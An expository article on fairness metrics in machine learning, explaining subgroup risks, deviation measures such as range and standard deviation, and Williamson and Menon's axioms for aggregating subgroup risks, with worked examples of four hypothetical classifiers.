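# Measuring the unfairness of learned predictors by subgroup deviation and subgroup aggregation

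## Subgroup risks and the problem of a single score

In machine learning, a predictor is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns a guess, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether two photographs show the same face. An algorithm fits the rule to past examples. The fitted rule almost always makes some mistakes, and it tends to make them more often for some groups of people than for others. Subgroup deviation and subgroup aggregation are two related ways of measuring this unevenness. Subgroup deviation measures how far apart the groups' error rates are. Subgroup aggregation combines the same rates into one number that also depends on how high they are. Williamson and Menon (2019) set out both constructions in *Fairness risk measures*. They took the mathematics from finance, where a risk measure reduces the many possible losses on an investment to a single number.

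Uneven error across subgroups is a familiar finding. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) cites standard examples, including racial disparities in the false alarms of tools that predict reoffending, and differences in accuracy across combinations of race and gender in models that classify people's gender. More recently, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that demographic disparities had persisted in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's ongoing test of face-verification algorithms, although the leading algorithms had changed.

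### From a predictor to its subgroup risks

Write X for the features of a case (an applicant's income and debts, for example), Y for the true label (repaid or defaulted) and f for the predictor, so that f(X) is its prediction. A loss function ℓ assigns a number, zero or more, to each pair of true label and prediction, and the number is larger when the prediction is worse. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor is its average loss over the whole population:

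risk of f = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Here E is the expectation, or average. Under zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate, because the average of ones and zeros is the fraction of ones. In ordinary training, we search a class of candidate predictors for the one with the lowest average loss on the available examples, which serves as an estimate of the risk.

A sensitive feature S, such as race or sex, splits the population into subgroups, one for each value. S may also combine several features, such as race and sex, to define intersectional subgroups, such as Black women. Leaving S out of the data does not ensure fairness, because other features usually carry much of the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject "fairness through unawareness" for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

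The subgroup risk L_s is the average loss over the members of one subgroup:

L_s(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | S = s]

The vertical bar means "among people for whom". If subgroup s makes up a share p_s of the population, and there are n subgroups, then averaging within each subgroup and weighting the results by size gives back the overall risk:

risk of f = p_1·L_1(f) + p_2·L_2(f) + … + p_n·L_n(f)

Suppose one subgroup holds 90 percent of the population and has an error rate of 5 percent, while the other holds 10 percent and has an error rate of 25 percent. By the identity, the overall error rate is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 percent, which looks respectable but poorly describes the errors in the smaller subgroup. Lowering the larger subgroup's error rate by one percentage point also reduces the overall rate nine times as much as the same change in the smaller subgroup. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*,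 a 2022 survey of methods that replace the average with another summary, warns that minimising the average can leave performance highly uneven across subgroups, and credits Williamson and Menon with pioneering the alternative.

They first treat all the subgroup risks as a single random variable, L, which is the risk of a subgroup picked at random with probability equal to its share of the population. With four subgroups, L is described by four risks and four weights. The overall risk is the mean of L, so ordinary training already depends on the subgroup risks, but only through their mean.

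A predictor is perfectly fair, in Williamson and Menon's definition, when L is constant, that is, when L_s(f) is the same for every subgroup s. Under zero-one loss this becomes

P(f(X) ≠ Y | S = s) = P(f(X) ≠ Y | S = s′) for all subgroups s and s′,

which is equality of error rates. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, had already proposed that condition and named its violation "disparate mistreatment", and Williamson and Menon do not present their ideal as new. What they add is a way of scoring departures from it.

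Whether a predictor meets the definition depends on the loss. A predictor with equal error rates across subgroups can have unequal risks if the loss counts a false alarm five times as heavily as a miss. Williamson and Menon hold that the loss should capture everything that matters about the task except fairness. The definition also doesn't limit how large the error can be, so if all errors count equally, a predictor that is wrong 40 percent of the time in every subgroup satisfies it perfectly. People still disagree about whether equal risk should be the ideal, particularly where outcomes in one subgroup are harder to predict.

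### Changing what is compared

The error rate is only one quantity that someone might want to equalise. Lum and colleagues call the quantity computed within each subgroup the base metric. The best-known group fairness criteria fit the scheme above with little changed except the base metric.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, uses the selection rate as its base metric. The selection rate is the share of a subgroup that receives the positive prediction, such as a loan offer. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) defines the criterion as equality of the expected prediction in every subgroup, so it again compares subgroup averages, but of the prediction instead of the loss. The criterion ignores the true label, and Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another at the same rate.

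Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, compares true positive rates. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of people who get the loan among those who would repay it. *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (Donini, Oneto and colleagues, 2018) shows that equal opportunity is the equal-risk condition with zero-one loss, restricted to people whose true label is positive. The only possible error among those people is a wrongful refusal.

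Equalised odds, from the same paper by Hardt and colleagues, requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Each subgroup therefore has two risks, one for people with a positive true label and one for people with a negative true label, and each risk must be equal across subgroups.

A toy example from Zafar and colleagues illustrates the differences. Three men and three women walk down a street, and two in each group carry an illegal weapon. A classifier (a predictor whose output is a category) decides whom to stop. The table gives four base metrics for three classifiers, C1, C2 and C3, with the men's figure first and the women's second.

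| Classifier | Share stopped | False positive rate | False negative rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 100%, 67% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 50% | 33%, 67% |
| C2 | 67%, 67% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 50% | 0%, 67% |
| C3 | 67%, 67% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 67%, 67% |

C2 meets demographic parity, since it stops two men and two women, but it judges every man correctly and gets two of the three women wrong. C1 has equal false positive rates but is unequal on every other measure. C3 has equal figures in every column, and Zafar and colleagues fault it only for disparate treatment, because it treats a man and a woman differently even when their other features are identical. But C3 is wrong about four of the six pedestrians, while C2 is wrong about two, and the women's error rate is the same under both. The choice of base metric determines which inequalities count, but not what to do when the more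 equal classifier is less accurate.

### From one gap to many

With two subgroups, measuring unfairness is fairly easy once the base metric is settled. The gap between their risks is |L_1 − L_2|, and the predictor with the smaller gap is more even. One could instead use the ratio of the two risks, which can change the ranking. Error rates of 1 and 3 percent are closer together than 20 and 24 percent by difference, but much further apart by ratio. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, regard the consequences of this choice as modest compared with what happens when the number of subgroups grows.

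There are n(n−1)/2 gaps between n subgroups, because each subgroup pairs with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Four subgroups have 6 gaps. In an experiment on the UCI Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting income, Monnier and colleagues combine sex and race into 10 subgroups, which have 45 gaps. Splitting each of these into six age bands would make 60 subgroups and 1,770 gaps.

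A computer can quickly calculate all the gaps from the n subgroup risks, however many there are, but the resulting lists are hard to compare. Two different gaps can always be ranked by size, whereas one predictor's list may have larger gaps than another's in some places and smaller gaps in others. We then can't say which predictor is fairer until someone decides how to trade one gap against another.

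Lum and colleagues point out that the early, well-known cases of disparity involved few groups with many people in each, so looking at the groups separately was enough. To show how quickly judging by eye stops working, they draw bar charts of the accuracy of three hypothetical spam filters, by the age of a text's author and by its language. It is hard to tell from the bars which filter's accuracy is most even across ages, or whether any one filter varies more with age than with language. Someone tuning a neural network may be choosing among hundreds or thousands of models rather than three.

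Monnier and colleagues defend summarising fairness in a single score because selecting a model, auditing it or checking it against a policy often requires one, as do training methods that build fairness into the quantity they minimise. They acknowledge the reasonable objections that fairness may call for close study of a particular setting and that any single score loses detail that tables and charts preserve. Lum and colleagues want a summary in addition to the detailed breakdown, which they also consider useful in its own right. Keeping both seems sensible, since a score that someone has chosen and can defend is at least easier to dispute than an impression from a bar chart.

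Lum and colleagues coined the term "meta-metric" for any rule that turns the list of base-metric values into a single score. Software and research papers contain many meta-metrics, mostly with little argument for choosing one over another. Monnier and colleagues find that researchers working on intersectional fairness usually choose the worst disparity, and tend to do so by default.

Williamson and Menon's two constructions are meta-metrics applied to subgroup risks. A deviation measure D(L) is a function of the subgroup risks that is zero when they are all equal and positive otherwise, so it measures how unevenly the predictor's losses fall. An aggregator R(L) combines the subgroup risks into one number to be minimized, such as their mean or maximum. It measures how badly the predictor does overall, given a choice of how much weight the worse-off subgroups should get. Both remain in use.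 *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), for instance, aggregates the risks of separate components and adds a penalty for deviation from their average.

Deviation measures and aggregators also require different things of the base metric. A deviation measure, such as the largest difference between subgroups, works the same whether high values are good or bad, because true positive rates of 80 and 90 percent are as far apart as the matching false negative rates of 20 and 10 percent. An aggregator needs a metric for which higher values are consistently worse. Error rates meet this requirement, and a true positive rate can be restated as a false negative rate to meet it. A selection rate has no fixed direction, since being selected may mean getting a loan or being stopped by the police.

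A small example is enough to show how much hangs on the choice of rule. Four classifiers perform the same task on a population of four equally large subgroups, which might be women and men in two age bands. These are their error rates:

| Classifier | Subgroup 1 | Subgroup 2 | Subgroup 3 | Subgroup 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 12% | 12% | 28% | 28% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
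| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |

Only C meets the definition of perfect fairness. A has a much higher error rate in one subgroup than in the other three. B has higher error rates in two subgroups than in the other two, though both are slightly lower than A's worst. D matches A in three subgroups and makes fewer errors in the fourth. Compared with C, D has the same 25 percent error rate in subgroup 4 and lower error rates in the other three.

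## Measuring how far apart subgroup risks lie

Classifier C is the only one of the four with equal error rates, and predictors trained on real data rarely manage that. Even if the subgroup risks are equal on the training examples, nothing guarantees that they will be equal on new cases. Williamson and Menon therefore define approximate fairness as well, in Definition 3 of their paper. The definition needs a deviation measure D and a tolerance ε, which is a number greater than zero. A predictor f is ε-approximately fair, with respect to D and the loss ℓ, when

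D(L(f)) ≤ ε

The subgroup risks may then differ, as long as their deviation is at most ε. The definition also covers a continuous sensitive feature such as income, because deviation can be defined for a random variable with any number of values.

Users have to supply D and ε themselves. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests fairness corrections in eight domains. It treats a gap of less than 10 percentage points between the selection rates of the most and least favoured groups as broadly acceptable, by research convention rather than legal standard. Such a limit doesn't carry over from one deviation measure to another. If we limit the range (the highest subgroup risk minus the lowest) to 10 points, classifiers A, B and D fail, but if we apply the same limit to the standard deviation, all four classifiers pass.

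Someone building a deviation measure has to decide what to compare each subgroup with, whether to compare by difference or ratio, and how to combine the resulting gaps. Monnier and colleagues organise these decisions into a taxonomy, which also has an optional step for weighting some gaps more than others.

### What to compare each subgroup with

The most thorough choice is to compare every pair of subgroups, which Monnier and colleagues call one-vs-all. This gives three gaps of 0 and three of 20 points for A, and two gaps of 0 and four of 16 points for B.

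The alternative, one-vs-mean, compares each subgroup with the average, so it needs only n comparisons for n subgroups. A's mean error rate is 15 percent, so three of its subgroups are 5 percentage points below the mean and the fourth is 15 points above it. B's mean is 20 percent, and every subgroup is 8 points from it. However, a change in one subgroup also shifts the mean. If the error rate in A's fourth subgroup rose from 30 to 50 percent, the mean would rise to 20 percent, and the other three subgroups would be 10 points from it instead of 5, even though their own error rates had not changed.

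Researchers of health and income inequality also use the best-off group as a reference, an option Monnier and colleagues leave out. *Equity-Oriented Monitoring in the Context of Universal Health Coverage* presents the overall average and the best-performing subgroup as the main alternatives for health statistics. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* calls comparison with the average reasonably intuitive and common to many measures. Measured from the best-off subgroup, the distances are 0, 0, 0 and 20 points in A and 0, 0, 16 and 16 in B. The totals are 20 and 32, so A now looks clearly more even.

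The philosopher Larry Temkin approached the choice of reference by asking who has a complaint about an unequal distribution of income, and against whom. *Complaints and Inequality* (Cowell and Ebert, 2002) puts this approach into formulas and lists three of the references Temkin considered: the best-off person, everyone who is better off, and the average. If we apply the second reference to error rates, each subgroup has a complaint against every subgroup with a lower rate. In A, the fourth subgroup has three complaints of 20 points, or 60 in total. In B, two subgroups each have two complaints of 16 points, or 64 in total. These totals equal the sums of all pairwise gaps, because every unequal pair has exactly one worse-off member.

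### Difference or ratio

Suppose a classifier is right 98 percent of the time for one subgroup and 99 percent of the time for another. The difference is one percentage point whether we compare accuracies or error rates, but the ratio depends on which we compare. The ratio of the accuracies is about 0.99, which looks nearly equal. The error rates are 2 percent and 1 percent, so the classifier is wrong twice as often for the first subgroup.

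Comparing accuracies instead of error rates can also reverse a ranking by ratio. Classifier B's highest error rate is 2.33 times its lowest, while classifier D's is 2.5 times its lowest, so B looks more even. But B's accuracies run from 72 to 88 percent, a ratio of 1.22, and D's run from 75 to 90 percent, a ratio of 1.20, so D looks more even.

Scanlan (2014) argues in *Race and Mortality Revisited* that the two ratios tend to move in opposite directions as an outcome becomes more or less common. For example, suppose 20 percent of an advantaged group and 37 percent of a disadvantaged group fail a test, and lowering the pass mark reduces these rates to 5 and 13 percent. The ratio of failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, while the ratio of pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09. Analysts could therefore disagree about whether the disparity grew or shrank, even though nobody's score changed.

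The difference gives the same answer in both framings, but it depends on how common the outcome is. In the test example, it falls from 17 points to 8. Scanlan finds the same pattern in US income data for 2004. As the threshold drops from 125 to 75 percent of the poverty line, the ratio of Black to white rates of falling below it rises from 2.08 to 2.48, while the difference falls from 16.1 to 10.6 points. An estimated effect size, which Scanlan describes as unaffected by prevalence, stays at 0.54 or 0.55. Similarly, when a classifier improves for everyone, we should expect the difference between subgroup error rates to tend to shrink and their ratio to grow, even if the obstacles that make one subgroup harder to classify remain.

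*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) uses published results for five face-recognition algorithms to show that the difference between two subgroups' error rates can rank algorithms very differently from the ratio. On white faces, one algorithm missed 23.3 percent of the women and 13.8 percent of the men, which was the largest difference of the five (9.6 points) but the smallest ratio (1.69). Another missed 4.2 percent of the women and 1.2 percent of the men, which was the smallest difference (3 points) but the largest ratio (3.46).

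Their own proposal is to ask how many test cases a statistician would need in order to detect the gap, and to call an algorithm less biased when the number is larger. For two error rates e_1 and e_2, the approximate number is proportional to

1 / (arcsin √e_1 − arcsin √e_2)²

The arcsine transformation stretches the scale near 0 and near 100 percent, so a one-point gap between rare errors weighs more than a one-point gap between common ones. Replacing error rates with accuracies leaves the result unchanged. By this measure, the two algorithms take middle places for white faces, with the more accurate one second and the other third.

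Another option is to keep ratios and require them to be small in every framing. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) does this with a measure called differential fairness. It starts from the "80 percent rule" in US employment regulation, under which there is evidence of adverse impact if a disadvantaged group's rate of some favourable outcome is less than 0.8 of an advantaged group's rate. Differential fairness extends the comparison to all pairs of intersectional subgroups and all outcomes, and its score is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. In the paper's example, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test, and two groups have normally distributed scores with means of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 1. The employer hires about 31 percent of the first group and 93 percent of the second, a ratio of about 3. It rejects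 about 69 percent and 7 percent, a ratio of 10.35, and this larger ratio determines the score.

Differences fit Williamson and Menon's framework better than ratios do. In explaining their axioms, they say that adding a constant to the loss does not change the unfairness. Adding 10 points to every error rate in A leaves the range at 20 but cuts the ratio of highest to lowest from 3 to 2. Ratios also require division by zero when a subgroup has no errors.

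When errors are rare, the difference between two subgroups' error rates can be small even though the ratio is large. Error rates of 0.1 and 0.4 percent would satisfy almost any limit on the difference, yet one rate is four times the other. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* notes that reviews of health-inequality research typically recommend reporting both differences and ratios, and the case for doing so seems just as strong for classifiers.

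### How to combine the gaps

Let m be the mean of the subgroup risks, and suppose for now that all n subgroups are the same size. Five common ways of turning differences into one score are:

- Range: max L_s − min L_s
- Largest distance from the mean: max |L_s − m|
- Mean absolute deviation: (|L_1 − m| + … + |L_n − m|) / n
- Standard deviation: √(((L_1 − m)² + … + (L_n − m)²) / n)
- Sum of pairwise gaps: |L_1 − L_2| + |L_1 − L_3| + …, with one term for each pair

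The range equals the largest pairwise gap and is popular, perhaps because it is easy to explain. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) uses it for false positive and false negative rates in a study of face-recognition models, and Lum and colleagues found it in FairLearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit. They also found papers using the largest distance from the mean and the mean absolute deviation. They found no one using the variance to summarise disparities between groups, although its square root, the standard deviation, is Williamson and Menon's first example of a deviation measure.

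All five belong to one family, apart from some division by constants. Monnier and colleagues describe it with the L_q norm, which combines k gaps g_1 to g_k as

(|g_1|^q + … + |g_k|^q)^(1/q)

When q is 1, this is the sum of the gaps. When q is 2, it squares the gaps first, so larger gaps count for more. As q grows without limit, only the largest gap matters. For distances from the mean, these three settings give the mean absolute deviation, the standard deviation and the largest distance, respectively. For pairwise gaps, setting q to 1 gives their sum, and the limit of large q gives the range.

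The remaining combination, squared pairwise gaps, gives the same ranking as the variance when the subgroups count equally, because the squared gaps over all pairs of n subgroups sum to n² times the variance. For A, the three gaps of 20 points give 3 × 20² = 1,200, and multiplying the variance of 75 by 4² also gives 1,200.

An ordered weighted average gives finer control. It sorts the gaps by size, multiplies each by a weight set by its rank, and adds the results. The weights sum to 1. Putting all the weight on the largest gap gives the maximum, and equal weights give the mean. An analyst might put half the weight on the largest of the six pairwise gaps and a tenth on each of the others. This gives A a score of 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × (20 + 20) = 14 and B a score of 0.5 × 16 + 0.1 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 12.8.

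A threshold indicator is the fraction of gaps that exceed a chosen limit. It ignores how far they exceed it, so with a limit of 10 points, a gap of 11 and a gap of 60 have the same effect. This suits someone who thinks small gaps are tolerable and wants as few large ones as possible, but the result can depend heavily on the limit.

The table gives the scores of the four classifiers, in percentage points except for the last two rows.

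| Deviation measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 | 16 | 0 | 15 |
| Largest distance from the mean | 15 | 8 | 0 | 11.25 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 7.5 | 8 | 0 | 5.63 |
| Standard deviation | 8.66 | 8 | 0 | 6.50 |
| Sum of pairwise gaps | 60 | 64 | 0 | 45 |
| Ordered weighted average (half on the largest gap) | 14 | 12.8 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Share of pairs more than 10 points apart | 50% | 67% | 0% | 50% |
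| Share of pairs more than 18 points apart | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

C scores zero throughout, as it must, even though its mean error rate of 25 percent is the highest of the four.

B is more even than A by the range and the standard deviation, but A is more even by the mean absolute deviation and the sum of pairwise gaps. A's subgroup risks lie 5, 5, 5 and 15 points from its mean, for a total of 30. B's four each lie 8 points from its mean, for a total of 32. The mean absolute deviation counts every point of distance equally, so A comes out slightly more even. The standard deviation squares the distances, so a distance of 15 counts nine times as much as a distance of 5, instead of three times. The squares add up to 25 + 25 + 25 + 225 = 300 for A and 4 × 64 = 256 for B. A's fourth subgroup supplies half of the absolute total and three quarters of the squared total.

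The pairwise gaps show the same pattern, with three gaps of 20 points in A and four of 16 in B. B has more total inequality, but A's is more concentrated. Raising q gradually gives more weight to concentration and less to the total, and for distances from the mean the ranking switches at a q of about 1.44. With the ordered weighted average of the pairwise gaps, it switches when the largest gap gets more than two sevenths of the weight and the other gaps share the rest equally. I can't find a reason to treat either number as a natural cutoff.

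Sums also grow with the number of subgroups. If we split each of A's four subgroups in half and each half keeps the original error rate, the sum of pairwise gaps rises from 60 to 240, because twelve pairs are unequal instead of three. The range, the mean absolute deviation and the standard deviation stay the same. A raw sum is therefore a poor way to compare, say, unfairness by sex with unfairness by age band.

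### Mutual information

Mutual information, the last method in the taxonomy, skips the comparison step. It measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. If predictions are wrong equally often in every subgroup, then learning which subgroup a person belongs to tells us nothing about whether the prediction for that person is wrong. Let W be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The mutual information between the subgroup S and W is the sum, over every combination of values s and w, of

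P(s, w) · log( P(s, w) / (P(s) · P(w)) )

The fraction compares how often s and w occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If they are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0. With base-2 logarithms, the sum is in bits. Classifier A scores 0.038 bits, B 0.030, D 0.023 and C 0. The order is the same under the standard deviation.

Researchers more often apply mutual information to the predictions themselves, to measure departures from demographic parity. Williamson and Menon consider this elegant, and it handles predictions with many classes and continuous sensitive features without modification. But it typically makes the training objective non-convex, so an algorithm may settle on a solution that is only locally optimal.

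One suggested convex alternative is covariance, which measures whether two numerical variables rise and fall together. It can miss inequality altogether when there are more than two subgroups. If four equally large subgroups, numbered 1 to 4, have error rates of 12, 28, 28 and 12 percent, the covariance between subgroup number and error is zero, even though the rates differ by up to 16 points.

Lum and colleagues object that the degree of dependence doesn't measure how large the disparities are. The figures above support this objection, since few readers would guess from 0.038 bits that one subgroup's error rate is 20 percentage points higher than the others'. Equal gaps can also produce very different scores. For two equally large subgroups, error rates of 0 and 10 percent give 0.052 bits, while rates of 45 and 55 percent give 0.007. Mutual information is useful for detecting that errors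 depend on subgroup, but a measure in percentage points is better for reporting how unequal the error rates are.

### Advantage and disadvantage

The mirror image of A has error rates of 20, 20, 20 and 0 percent. Its mean is also 15 percent, but one subgroup is much better off than the rest, whereas in A one is much worse off. It gets the same scores as A on every measure in the table because these measures are two-sided, meaning they treat a subgroup below the mean error rate the same as one equally far above it.

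A one-sided measure counts only disadvantage. One example is the largest distance above the mean, max(L_s − m), which is 15 points for A and 5 for its mirror image. Another is the upper semideviation, the standard deviation formula with zero in place of every deviation below the mean. It equals 7.5 points for A and 4.33 for the mirror image. The deviation measure that Williamson and Menon develop furthest, based on conditional value at risk, is also one-sided.

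Making the mean absolute deviation one-sided by leaving out the better-off subgroups halves every classifier's score and preserves the ranking, because distances above the mean and distances below it always have the same total. Leaving out one side of the mean matters only when a measure gives extra weight to large distances, for example by squaring them.

The reference point also matters. If we add up each subgroup's distance from the best-off one, A scores 20 and its mirror image scores 60, because three subgroups in the mirror image trail the best one by 20 points each. The mirror image is three times as unfair as A by this measure, whereas A is three times as unfair by distance above the mean. So anyone who says that a measure "focuses on the disadvantaged" should say what the disadvantage is relative to.

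One-sided measures, like aggregators, only work if we know which direction is bad, and for selection rates the bad direction depends on the application. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, one model predicts who will pass the bar exam, so a minority-to-majority ratio below 0.8 is unfavourable to the minority. Two lending models predict default, so for them ratios above 1 are unfavourable.

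### Two subgroups of unequal size

The standard deviation has one more property that is easy to overlook. Suppose there are only two subgroups, with risks L_0 and L_1, and that the second makes up a share p of the population. The mean risk is then

m = (1 − p)·L_0 + p·L_1

Subtracting m from each risk shows that the first subgroup lies p·|L_0 − L_1| from the mean and the second lies (1 − p)·|L_0 − L_1| from it. The smaller subgroup is always further away, because the larger one pulls the mean towards itself. The variance is the average of the squared distances, weighted by the subgroups' shares:

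(1 − p)·p²·(L_0 − L_1)² + p·(1 − p)²·(L_0 − L_1)² = p(1 − p)·(L_0 − L_1)²

Taking the square root gives

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) · |L_0 − L_1|

Williamson and Menon's worked example for two subgroups gives the standard deviation as ½·|L_0 − L_1|. This is correct only when the subgroups are the same size, which the example doesn't state. The factor is smaller for unequal subgroups, falling to 0.3 when the smaller one is 10 percent of the population and about 0.1 when it is 1 percent.

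This doesn't change how predictors rank within a single population, since every predictor's gap is multiplied by the same factor, but it does change how large a gap a fixed tolerance allows. With ε set at 2 percentage points, Definition 3 permits a gap of 4 points between two equal halves of a population, 6.7 points if the smaller subgroup is 10 percent of the population, and about 20 points if it is 1 percent. The mean absolute deviation shrinks even faster as the smaller subgroup gets smaller, because its factor is 2p(1 − p), or 0.18 for a minority of 10 percent. The range is always the full gap between the two subgroups, whatever their sizes. Giving both subgroups equal weight in the standard deviation removes the effect of size and restores the factor of one half.

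## From deviation to aggregation: the seven axioms

If we simply chose the predictor with the smallest deviation, we would pick classifier C, which has the highest mean error rate of the four. Williamson and Menon instead minimise the overall risk and the deviation together:

risk of f + λ · D(L(f))

The positive number λ (lambda) sets how much the average error may rise in exchange for a lower deviation. With λ = 2, the average error may rise by up to two percentage points for each point cut from the deviation.

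The overall risk is the mean of the subgroup risks, so both terms depend on the predictor only through L. The penalised objective is therefore itself an aggregator:

R(L) = E(L) + λ · D(L)

Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. With the standard deviation as D, the four classifiers score as follows, in percentage points:

| λ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
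| 1 | 23.7 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

Classifier D has the lowest score in the first two rows, but C has the lowest at λ = 2. So a familiar deviation measure with an ordinary λ can produce an aggregator that ranks C above D, even though no subgroup is better off under C. Williamson and Menon set out seven axioms to separate acceptable aggregators from the rest.

### Axioms from finance

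In finance, a risk measure R(Z) scores an investment whose loss Z is uncertain. Someone who wants Z to stay "more or less" below a limit c can require that R(Z) ≤ c, as Rockafellar and Uryasev (2011) explain in *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation*. Many candidates for R exist, including the mean, a quantile and the worst case, and they have different faults. In *Coherent measures of risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed a set of standards and called the measures that meet them coherent.

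Williamson and Menon replace the possible futures with subgroups, and the probabilities of those futures with the subgroups' shares of the population. Z is then a list of subgroup risks. They call R a fairness risk measure if it satisfies these conditions for all lists Z and Z′ and every constant c:

| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | R((1−t)Z + tZ′) ≤ (1−t)R(Z) + tR(Z′) for 0 < t < 1 | A blend of two lists scores no more than the same blend of their scores |
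| Positive homogeneity | R(0) = 0, and R(cZ) = cR(Z) for c > 0 | Doubling every risk doubles the score |
| Monotonicity | R(Z) ≤ R(Z′) if Z ≤ Z′ | If no subgroup's risk is higher, the score is not higher |
| Lower semicontinuity | The set of Z with R(Z) ≤ c is closed | If lists scoring at most c approach a limit, the limit also scores at most c |
| Translation invariance | R(Z + c) = R(Z) + c | Adding 10 points to every risk adds 10 points to the score |
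| Aversity | R(Z) > E(Z) unless Z is constant | Inequality always adds something to the mean |
| Law invariance | R(Z) = R(Z′) if Z and Z′ have the same distribution | Only the risks and the population shares matter, not which subgroup has which risk |

The first five axioms define a coherent measure. Artzner and colleagues did not state lower semicontinuity, because they assumed a finite number of possible futures and finite scores. Rockafellar and Uryasev point out that, under those assumptions, convexity already makes R continuous. This also holds for subgroups defined by sex or race, because there are finitely many of them. Lower semicontinuity therefore adds a requirement only when the sensitive feature has infinitely many values, such as income. Williamson and Menon describe it as a technical condition that avoids problems with limits.

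### Convexity and the splitting of subgroups

Williamson and Menon's main argument for convexity is that a non-convex measure could be lowered just by dividing people into finer subgroups. They start from a standard fact: for a positively homogeneous R, convexity is equivalent to subadditivity, which means R(Z + Z′) ≤ R(Z) + R(Z′). They then write the risks of two subgroups as a sum, (L_0, L_1) = (L_0, 0) + (0, L_1). If R is not convex, they say, then

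R(L_0, L_1) > R(L_0, 0) + R(0, L_1)

and splitting the population has made the measure smaller. (They also multiply each piece by its subgroup's share, but then the pieces no longer add up to the original list.)

The inequality doesn't follow, because when subadditivity fails, it fails for some pair of lists, which need not be this pair. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) repeat the argument more cautiously in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*. They say that a non-convex measure "may not be subadditive", but draw the same conclusion.

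The sum on the right also has no clear meaning here. R(L_0, 0) is the score of an imaginary predictor that makes no errors in the second subgroup, and nobody scores a predictor by adding up separate scores for its subgroups. An analyst who splits a subgroup applies R once, to a longer list of risks. In finance, it makes sense to compare the risk of a combination with the sum of the separate risks, because investors can hold two positions at once. *A composition between risk and deviation measures* (2015) accordingly traces subadditivity to the principle of diversification.

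A quantile, called value at risk in finance, is a good test because it is not convex. Here it is the lowest error rate that covers at least 75 percent of the population, with each person assigned their subgroup's rate. Suppose that classifier A's first two subgroups are younger and older men, and the last two are younger and older women. By sex alone, the error rates are 10 percent for men and 20 percent for women, so the quantile is 20. The inequality fails, because 20 is not greater than 10 + 20. Yet if we split both sexes by age, the rates become 10, 10, 10 and 30 percent, and the quantile falls to 10. The score halves even though the split reveals a subgroup with an error rate of 30 percent. The worry about splitting is therefore justified, although the argument for it doesn't work.

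We can repair the argument by also using law invariance. Before the split, both halves of the women count as having a rate of 20 percent, so the list is (10, 10, 20, 20). After the split, it is (10, 10, 10, 30), which by law invariance has the same score as (10, 10, 30, 10). The midpoint of these two lists is (10, 10, 20, 20), so by convexity it scores no more than they do. The same reasoning covers a split into any number of equal parts. An analyst therefore can't lower the score of a convex, law-invariant measure by splitting a group in this way.

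However, a weaker property, Schur convexity, would be enough. It requires that shifting risk from a worse-off subgroup to an equally large better-off one, without reversing their order, never raises the score. Tsang and Shehadeh note that convexity and symmetry together imply Schur convexity. The case for full convexity rests more on Williamson and Menon's other reason, that it makes training easier.

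Many training losses are convex in the model's parameters, so any local minimum is also a global one. Suppose every subgroup risk is convex in this way, and compare two parameter settings with the setting halfway between them. At the midpoint, each subgroup's risk is at most the average of its risks at the two ends. By monotonicity, the value of R at the midpoint is then at most its value on these averaged risks, which by convexity is at most the average of its values at the two ends. The objective is therefore convex. Without monotonicity, R could be larger at the midpoint than on the averaged risks, so the objective may not be convex even though R is. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) also uses monotonicity and convexity to combine the risks of a system's separate units.

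### The reasons for the other axioms

**Positive homogeneity** keeps the choice of predictor from depending on the units of the loss. Mean plus variance violates this axiom. In percentage points, A scores 15 + 75 = 90 and C scores 25, so C looks better. In fractions, A scores 0.15 + 0.0075 = 0.1575 and C scores 0.25, so A looks better. Williamson and Menon call this axiom desirable but not essential, and they think it is the only one that could be relaxed without causing problems.

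**Monotonicity** matters to Williamson and Menon chiefly because it preserves convexity in training. They add that, intuitively, overall risk should not increase when every subgroup's risk decreases. I would put that reason first, since an aggregator without monotonicity can give a better score when people are made worse off. Even a monotonic aggregator can leave the score unchanged when some subgroups improve. The maximum gives C and classifier D the same score of 25, because it ignores the three subgroups in which D makes fewer errors.

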